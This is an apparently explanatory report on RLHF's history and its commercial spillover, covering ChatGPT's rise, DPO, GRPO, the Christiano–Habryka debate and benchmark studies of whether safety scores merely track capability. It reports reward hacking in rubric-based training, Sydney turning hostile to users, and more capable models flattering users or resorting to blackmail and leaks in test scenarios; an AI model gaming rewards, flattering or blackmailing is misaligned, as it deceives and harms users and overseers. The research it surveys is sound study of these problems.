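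The table below compares the 175-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks, with a few examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with text prediction mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
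| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the smallest model, a stronger KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point. They raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value, but the losses remained and the model's reward fell sharply.

The researchers wanted a low alignment tax for safety reasons, because if aligned models perform worse, customers have an incentive to use unaligned ones. But every competitor will also want to adopt a safety technique that costs little and barely reduces performance.

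These scores are a problem for a spillover test that relies on capability benchmarks. A reviewer in early 2022 who compared GPT-3 with and without RLHF on these four benchmarks would have found a clear loss from the first version and gains and losses of a few points from the second. Neither result would have given the reviewer a reason to withhold the technique. The sign of spillover was in the preference ratings, which showed that customers would be much happier with the new model.

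### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called the model a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished its text-prediction training early that year. The main addition was a set of dialogues that trainers wrote, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies.

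The change was larger for users than this suggests. During most of the InstructGPT project, people had to join a waiting list to use OpenAI's models, and they often had to word a request carefully to get a useful answer. ChatGPT was free and open to the public, and people could simply talk to it, asking follow-up questions or pointing out errors, which it would often correct. It also refused some inappropriate requests, which made it less likely to embarrass a company that offered it to customers. It still wrote plausible falsehoods, and it was long-winded, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

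ChatGPT reached a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). The bank UBS, cited by the think tank ITIF (2023), estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December 2022 and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023. TikTok had needed about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. UBS considered ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). These are an outside analyst's estimates, but the general picture is undisputed. OpenAI was soon testing a $20 monthly subscription. By December 2026, it reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

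Google reacted within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times account that the company saw a "code red" threat to its search business and was greatly expanding its efforts to catch up. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai brought the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings on speeding up the company's AI work. Three years later, Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declared his own code red over Google's Gemini.

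RLHF does not fully explain ChatGPT's success. OpenAI's customers were already using InstructGPT models, which were also trained with RLHF, by March 2022, and there was no comparable boom. ChatGPT's better underlying model, chat format and free access must explain much of the difference. But a free chatbot built on the unmodified GPT-3 would have answered many questions with more questions, and probably would not have kept 100 million users. How much the boom sped up AI as a whole is disputed.

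### What has extended or replaced RLHF

By 2026 developers had found substitutes for most parts of the original recipe. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, describes it as training the language model on a loss built from the Bradley–Terry formula. The derivation is short. For any reward r, there is a best possible model under the KL penalty, and for that model

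r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) depends on the request but not on the answer. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so c(x) cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −E[log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])]

Every term is now a probability that the language model computes, so the developer can train the model directly on people's choices, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. This made preference training easier for small teams to copy.

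The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes another substitution, a shift from human labels towards AI-generated feedback. A model compares the answers, perhaps following written principles, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. This is faster and cheaper than hiring contractors, but the model being trained may pick up the judging model's mistakes.

The most important change for capabilities is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares a mathematics answer with the known solution, or runs code to see whether it passes its tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method keeps the RLHF objective and changes only the source of the reward. It has driven much of the progress in models that reason at length before they answer. It also leaves out the safety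 part of RLHF, since checking a mathematics answer rewards correctness and doesn't measure whether the model is honest or harmless.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that many realistic tasks have no reliable automatic check, and they see a growing reliance on RLHF for those tasks.

### How Chinese developers use these methods

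Chinese laboratories have added to the American recipe as well as copying it. DeepSeek developed *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which many others have since used. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that one attempt in four is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The older algorithm in InstructGPT needed an additional network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO saves the computation that network required.

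DeepSeek used this algorithm to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model, using only rules that checked whether answers were correct and properly formatted. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, quotes DeepSeek's explanation that it avoided a neural reward model because one might suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. The company also tried process supervision, which rewards each step, but gave it up partly for the same reason. Reward hacking, which OpenAI's researchers had encountered in their summarization work in 2019, thus influenced a Chinese company's choice of method several years later.

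*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, describes how the company trains the model on tasks whose answers no rule can check. The model judges the answers itself against a written list of criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. Conventional RLHF would instead use many human labels to train a reward model that gives each answer a single score. According to the report, DeepSeek's method needs only a small set of human labels and produces very robust scores.

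*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that such methods are robust in general. It examined training on written criteria in medicine and science, though not DeepSeek's own system. With weak judges, models gained scores that a stronger panel of AI judges did not confirm. Better judges reduced the problem, but even then the answers became more complete while their accuracy, relevance and overall quality fell.

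Other Chinese developers have concentrated on agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, describes new reinforcement learning algorithms that let a model learn continuously from long sequences of actions, to improve how it plans and corrects itself. Zhipu also adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's.

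## The dispute over how much RLHF research sped up AI

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended the RLHF research he had helped to lead at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Some of the forum's readers thought RLHF had made AI profitable too soon and so brought dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, challenged Christiano in the comments, and the two tried to quantify the spillover. Neither was neutral, since Christiano was defending his own work and Habryka had been warning for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI.

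### Why Christiano thought the effect was small

Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. By his account, most researchers before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in how such training might eventually fail. He wanted a working version so that people could study its failures and then build on it with more ambitious methods such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer.

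He thought RLHF still mattered little to companies' revenue in early 2023. Developers could get nearly the same behaviour from *supervised fine-tuning*, the first step of the RLHF recipe, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. They could fix many obvious faults with cruder methods.

As models improved, RLHF would matter more, but more people would also have a reason to invent it. Christiano called its adoption increasingly *overdetermined*, meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. If he is right, the first team to develop RLHF is responsible only for how much earlier it arrived than it would have otherwise.

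He also argued that safety research in general is likely to account for a small part of progress in capabilities, because safety researchers are few, they are not trying to speed AI up, and each extra person adds less in a crowded field. Christiano accepted that this argument is about averages and that the details of a case could overturn it. A small group can have a large effect if it works on the one thing holding products back, and Habryka believed that RLHF researchers had done this.

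Christiano's remaining argument would apply even if RLHF had sped AI up considerably. He compared keeping AI unhelpful with lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. Holding back RLHF would also create an *overhang*, a gap between what AI can already do and what people think it can do. For example, spending on the largest training run might have doubled each year, rising from $1 billion to $8 billion in three years. If it instead stays at $1 billion for those three years because people doubt what AI can do, and a popular product then changes their minds, companies may jump most of the way to $8 billion at once. Safety researchers would lose years they could have spent studying the systems in between. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he thought these effects would cancel most of the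 benefit of a delay.

ChatGPT's success is some evidence that overhangs exist, because the public had badly underestimated models that were already on sale. But companies cannot quickly turn money into chips and skilled staff, so the jump would probably not erase all of any delay. Governments might also use the extra time.

In a footnote he added long after the original post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

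### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. It had raised OpenAI's valuation and started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF because he considered it almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. When UBS's estimate of ChatGPT's users appeared in February, he raised his figure by half.

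Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He also objected to the $10 billion, arguing that investment in AI depended on other factors too, including GPT-3, the Transformer, Google's choices and Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI. If each of these got credit on Habryka's scale, he said, the total would far exceed all the variation there was to explain.

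Habryka then explained his calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and guessed that about half of that could vary from year to year. About half of the variation, or $50–125 billion, would depend on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far. Another commenter thought the totals were much too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together, of which $10 billion would be a fifth.

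Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and said he would probably accept a rise of 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection, because variances add up and effects do not. If 100 independent causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is

√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

so many causes can each have a $10 billion effect without exceeding the variation in the total.

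Christiano and Habryka agreed about the added investment but disagreed about how much sooner it would bring human-level AI. Christiano thought a lasting 2–5% rise in investment might bring it forward by one or two weeks, and a rise in a single year by less than a week. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by one to four weeks overall, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly towards human-level AI than most investment did, so he guessed that each dollar would count three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and he worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the laboratories already in the lead.

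### Whether someone else would have built it

Habryka did not think RLHF was bound to be developed anyway. More than two years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other capability-focused laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff had joined. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3 and would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held off if Christiano had warned him about the commercial effect. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

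Schulman later confirmed part of this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that GPT-3 had turned his team towards language models. He added that many people were thinking about chatbots at the time, including at Google, whose chatbots he remembered as fun but not very useful. That interest does not show that anyone else was close to using RLHF for chatbots. By 2022 an independent team would have been hard to find anyway, because people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI had moved to both DeepMind and Anthropic.

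If another team would soon have built RLHF anyway, having it early also added little safety. Christiano answered that an early start let researchers move on sooner to harder problems. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. On that evidence, the researchers could have waited. A reviewer in 2017 who accepted his forecast would have had to guess the spillover and would also have overestimated the safety benefit.

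### Why capability researchers had ignored it

Habryka also described earlier arguments about RLHF, some with Christiano. He remembered Christiano thinking that a commercial effect as large as ChatGPT's was quite unlikely. He recalled Christiano arguing that if RLHF were what kept language models from making large profits, researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already have been working on it, and they were not. Habryka said he might be misremembering the details. Christiano said his position had been that RLHF was certain to come sooner or later, and that his team did it before it mattered commercially.

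This efficiency argument assumes that companies know what will sell, so a technique that no company is pursuing must have little commercial value. It will tempt anyone who applies the spillover test, because checking what companies are pursuing seems easier than forecasting a technique's value. Willison (2023), however, quotes an account of a betting pool among OpenAI staff on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the product reached a million users in five days. If people inside the company were wrong by a factor of ten about a finished product, other companies' lack of interest in one of the techniques behind it was poor evidence of low commercial value.

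### The interface or the training method

Much of the dispute was over whether ChatGPT would have been as popular without reinforcement learning. Christiano thought it would have been, provided that OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. He put more weight on the conversational format and easy access, which suddenly showed the public how far language models had come. Habryka thought this method, called supervised fine-tuning, was worse than reinforcement learning. He thought good training data would have been much harder to produce, and OpenAI would have had less control over what the model said, including how often it said something controversial.

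OpenAI had released models that allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Available | Training after text prediction | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | 2020 | None | Developers |
| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | Imitation of human answers and of the model's own top-rated answers | Developers |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Developers |
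| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Reward model and reinforcement learning, with added dialogues | Anyone, free |

*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* relays OpenAI's later explanation that text-davinci-002 was trained without reinforcement learning, contrary to what many people had assumed. Because a leading model of early 2022 lacked this step, the lack of a boom around that period's instruction-following models is weaker evidence against RLHF's importance than it first appears.

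The fairest comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which both came from the GPT-3.5 family, although OpenAI may have changed more than the training method. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* had both models classify 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the request, text-davinci-003 scored slightly lower, at 87.2% against 91.6%. Without examples, it scored over 30% higher than text-davinci-002. It was also much better at writing poetry, and its summaries were about 65% longer. Scale had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in a good result. Still, it is plausible that reinforcement learning did little for developers, who knew to include examples, and much more for members of the public, who just ask their question.

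OpenAI's staff gave evidence for both sides. When text-davinci-003 was released, Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that people preferred it although it was not fundamentally more capable, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed little difference between the models but that ChatGPT was easier to use. Liam Fedus credited the added conversational data. Leike said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, but that the team had made ChatGPT better at doing what people wanted, which was the purpose of RLHF. He also said that OpenAI did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

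A deeper problem with the comparison is that text-davinci-002 also depended on human ratings. People scored the model's answers, and OpenAI trained it to imitate those with full marks. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* called this a form of reinforcement learning, and others objected to the label. Either way, comparing the two models shows how two ways of using human feedback differ, but not what OpenAI could have sold without any human feedback.

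In his interview with Patel, Schulman said he did not think that a single round of training on human-written answers would have produced ChatGPT, since a model has trouble fitting even excellent human writing that it might not have produced itself. Several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have got "pretty close", but he said that process looked more like reinforcement learning. This supports Christiano's claim that OpenAI could have managed without the full RLHF method. But the substitute would have taken considerable work, and it uses the main idea of RLHF, which is to let people correct what the model writes.

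Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became a possible test case in February 2023, when it turned hostile to some users. Habryka cited a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that supervised fine-tuning could not produce a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the training badly, because Sydney repeated itself more than text-davinci-002 did. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the case is weak evidence for either view. The exchange did produce a useful suggestion that the two methods differ modestly in the quality of their good answers and more in how often they give terrible ones. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot may care most about the terrible answers, which average scores on ordinary benchmarks measure poorly.

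### Later evidence on supervised fine-tuning

Four months after the exchange, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how much a model could learn by imitation. It trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, 750 of them from online forums and most of the rest written by hand. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers with those of commercial models on 300 requests, and rated them equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003 and 43% against GPT-4. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46.

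These results support Christiano's view of ordinary conversation, with two reservations. LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. LIMA was also less dependable than commercial products. It gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and Zhou and colleagues warned that an adversarial request could often draw out a weak answer. LIMA's training data included only 13 safety examples, so these failures don't show the best that imitation could do, but they are the kind that worried Habryka.

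Later research has mostly found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why this is so, since a reward model contains no information that was not already in people's ratings, and training on the ratings directly should work at least as well. They found most support for the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a crossword. A developer can learn a fairly simple checker from the ratings, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among the models that score well on that checker. *RLSR* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning followed instructions better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, even when both methods used the same human-written answers.

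By 2025 a slogan had spread that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises to new kinds of problem. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objected that some of the experiments behind this slogan trained models too briefly, used data of uneven quality, or relied on small or old models. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) went further and found that supervised fine-tuning can generalise better if its data are carefully mixed and come from as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning would use.

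*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) further blurs the line between the methods. In its experiments, every answer that a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced during reinforcement learning, right or wrong, was saved. A fresh copy of the model then learned to imitate those answers in the same order, and it performed about as well as the original on mathematics and science tests. Imitation could therefore reproduce the gains, but only after reinforcement learning had produced them. If this holds for larger models, a state that shared an archive of such answers might hand over most of the resulting capability without sharing any algorithm.

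The leading developers have chosen reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as predominant in frontier post-training, and *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) says it became central with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. This counts against the idea that imitation can fully replace it. It does not show that Habryka was right about 2022, because much of the newer training uses automatic checks of mathematics and code instead of human preferences, and developers might have arrived at it without RLHF. A supervised chatbot built on GPT-3.5 would probably have been good enough to start a boom, perhaps some months later and with more embarrassing failures.

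### Applying the estimates to a rival

If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work brought it forward by a few days. The estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten, though they measure slightly different things: Christiano's covers one person's contribution over four years, and Habryka's covers a method's share in one product. A government willing to tolerate two weeks of spillover would have shared RLHF on Christiano's figure and withheld it on Habryka's. Both men knew the research well, had access to each other's arguments, and were estimating something that had already happened. More facts about RLHF might not have resolved their disagreement, which was mainly about what would have happened without it. Christiano thought they persistently disagreed about how much the development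 of technology depends on fundamentals rather than chance.

Neither man was estimating what China gained, and a global speed-up can leave the gap between two states unchanged. Suppose the United States is 30 weeks ahead and a safety technique saves any developer four weeks. If both countries use it, both advance by four weeks and the lead stays at 30. If only the United States uses it, the lead grows to 34 weeks, and sharing it later would return the lead to 30. Someone who fears powerful AI whoever builds it would count four weeks of harm when both countries use the technique, while an official concerned only with the lead would count none.

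If Christiano was right about the interface, much of the effect also came from the public demonstration that people wanted a chatbot, which every foreign company could see without reading a paper on RLHF. Withholding the papers would have slowed a rival that already had a model as good as GPT-3.5, but Schulman's account suggests it could still have come close to the same result by having people edit the model's answers. A rival without such a model would have needed to build one first.

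## Measuring capability spillover by experiment

Christiano and Habryka's estimates differed by a factor of ten largely because each had to imagine a world without RLHF. Experiments can replace some of that guesswork. A developer can train two otherwise identical models, one with a technique and one without, and compare them. Researchers have also found ways to check whether a safety benchmark is really measuring general ability, and to express a technique's benefit as an equivalent amount of extra computing power.

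### Comparing a model before and after

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose first measuring how much a technique improves a safety score, such as resistance to adversarial attacks, and then checking whether it also improves general ability. The second step uses tasks on which scores tend to correlate with general ability, such as classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, or earning points in Atari games. A good technique improves the *safety–capabilities balance*, meaning that it makes the model safer than ordinary progress in AI would have.

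Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with three models. Model A is the starting point, Model B is safer than A but no more capable, and Model C is both safer and more capable. B and C might get the same safety score, but greater intelligence can also make a model more dangerous, so they count only B as a clear improvement.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked example is anomaly detection, which tends to improve as image classifiers become more accurate. A common score is the chance that the detector rates a random anomalous image as more anomalous than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. On their plot of detection against ImageNet accuracy, a method that improved accuracy moved a classifier up along this trend, so the classifier was no safer than expected for its accuracy. Another kind of method raised detection above the trend.

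The gain above the trend is *differential safety progress*, which can be written as

D = ΔS − bΔC

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in capability, and b is the slope of the trend. Suppose each extra point of accuracy normally comes with 0.8 points of detection. A technique that raises accuracy from 70 to 75 and detection from 60 to 64 has D = 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. One that leaves accuracy at 70 and raises detection to 68 has D = 8.

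A government applying the spillover test needs to know ΔC as well as D. A technique that added 5 points of accuracy and 20 points of detection would have D = 16, an excellent safety result, but would still give a rival 5 points of accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers look for techniques with almost no effect on capability.

Because the two models differ only in the technique, comparing them shows the technique's effects. This comparison is the best evidence a reviewer can get before deciding whether to share, but it covers only the abilities the researcher thought to test. By this test, InstructGPT was close to being a Model B, since it was more truthful than GPT-3 and scored about the same on capability benchmarks.

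### Checking whether a safety score measures general ability

The before-and-after test also assumes that the safety score measures safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, examined that assumption. Hendrycks, who had earlier argued for distinguishing safety from capability, supplied the idea for the paper, which measured the distinction across dozens of models.

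Their method has four steps.

1. Test m models on b capability benchmarks and put the results in a table, the *benchmark matrix* B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating.
3. Find the *first principal component*, PC₁, which is the weighting of the benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. The capabilities score of model i is its weighted total, (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
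4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the rankings. The result is the *capabilities correlation*.

If no two models tie, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, or 100%, and opposite rankings give −1.

Five invented models and two capability benchmarks are enough to do this by hand. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest score, and a higher safety score means a safer model.

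| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capabilities score (rank) | Truthfulness (rank) | Resistance to flattery (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.0 (1) | 35 (1) | 80 (5) |
| B | 30 | 70 | 0.0 (3) | 50 (2) | 60 (2) |
| C | 40 | 50 | −0.5 (2) | 55 (3) | 75 (4) |
| D | 50 | 60 | 0.5 (4) | 60 (4) | 65 (3) |
| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 (5) | 70 (5) | 40 (1) |

The mathematics scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 14.14, so model B's 30 becomes (30 − 40)/14.14 = −0.71. The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and the same standard deviation, so B's 70 becomes +0.71. With two rescaled benchmarks that rise together, the first principal component always weights them equally, at 1/√2 each. B's capabilities score is therefore (−0.71 + 0.71)/√2 = 0. With more benchmarks, the weights differ and a computer has to find them.

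For truthfulness, only models B and C change rank between the two orderings, each by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resistance to flattery, the rank differences are 4, 1, 2, 1 and 4, so Σd² is 38 and ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. The truthfulness benchmark gives a buyer little information beyond the capability benchmarks, whereas the more capable of these models tend to flatter more.

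### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, trained only to predict text, on 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. One principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models, so a single capabilities score was a fair summary of a model's results. Later models have long since overtaken Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, which were two of the strongest tested.

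Ren and colleagues use two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, as a reference point for a high correlation. Scores on their mathematics sections have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks in the study had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers treat correlations below 40% as low. The table below gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher is safer.

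| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
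| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks from an attacking model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

A developer could have raised its scores on the first three by training a larger model, without any new safety technique. Around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. The MT-Bench result matters most for RLHF because it suggests that, across models on the market, people's preferences largely followed general ability. InstructGPT was an earlier exception, since people preferred its smallest version to a far more capable GPT-3.

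Even the choice of formula can change the result. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. Ren and colleagues show that it splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(q − c)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence and q is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. If a model's stated confidence is always 60% and it is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated. So is a model whose confidence is always 90% and that is right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the second model is right more often. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the first part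 alone, had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy.

### Whether intuition can replace the measurement

Ren and colleagues conclude that intuitive arguments predict these correlations poorly. In one of their examples, robustness to adversarial inputs, someone could argue that resisting trick questions is a separate skill from intelligence, or that a more intelligent system will see through them. The jailbreak results fit the separate-skill argument, but ANLI, an older set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, had a capabilities correlation of 81.5%, which fits the other.

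Bias benchmarks show a similar split. BBQ asks questions about people from different groups. When the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer, scores have a −37.3% correlation with general capabilities. When it does, the task is ordinary reading comprehension and the correlation is 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the second kind of question as a safety result.

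The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the correlations. Nobody asked researchers to predict the correlations and then scored their predictions. Hendrycks wrote the opposing arguments, and the paper shows that plausible ones exist on both sides. It also omits the arguments about weapons knowledge because the negative correlation there was obvious, so intuition worked in at least one case. Still, the results show that a reviewer shouldn't rely on a benchmark's name or subject when a measurement is available.

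A capabilities correlation also doesn't measure a technique's spillover. More capable models know more about biology, which explains the −87.5% correlation, but a technique that removed knowledge of pathogens might leave the rest of a model intact or damage its grasp of medicine. Only comparing the model before and after the technique is applied would show which. A low correlation doesn't make a technique safe to share either. Jailbreak resistance is only weakly correlated with general ability, but a bank may need it before it will buy a chatbot. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

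### Newer models and less stable correlations

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent check in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by average score on two knowledge tests. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60, but behaved worse in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or information leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour.

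That second result weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues widened the group to 40 models, though the difference could be due to chance. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08 in the original group and 0.34 in a wider group of 41. The jailbreak tests differ from those of 2024, so this is not a failed replication, but a reviewer relying on the older figures would have expected a negative correlation.

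Correlations measured across a small group of models can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks when they tested seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A government looking only at the few leading models would always face this problem.

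Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. Within companies, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged close to zero. How a company trains its models may therefore matter more for safety than their general ability, although the researchers stress that none of this establishes cause.

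Other work from 2026 also supports the main lesson of 2024, that safety scores differ greatly in how closely they follow capability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight agents that operate phones and found that capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one safety-related score and 0.239 with another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews 40 benchmarks, notes early evidence from several of them that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. The individual figures need to be measured again for each generation of models.

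### Compute-equivalent gain

A government cannot use either method to judge how much a gain in capability is worth. Five extra points on a mathematics test may be harder to achieve than ten on a reading test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert such gains into a common unit by estimating how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique.

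1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to reach p* without the technique.
4. The *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG) is C′/C.

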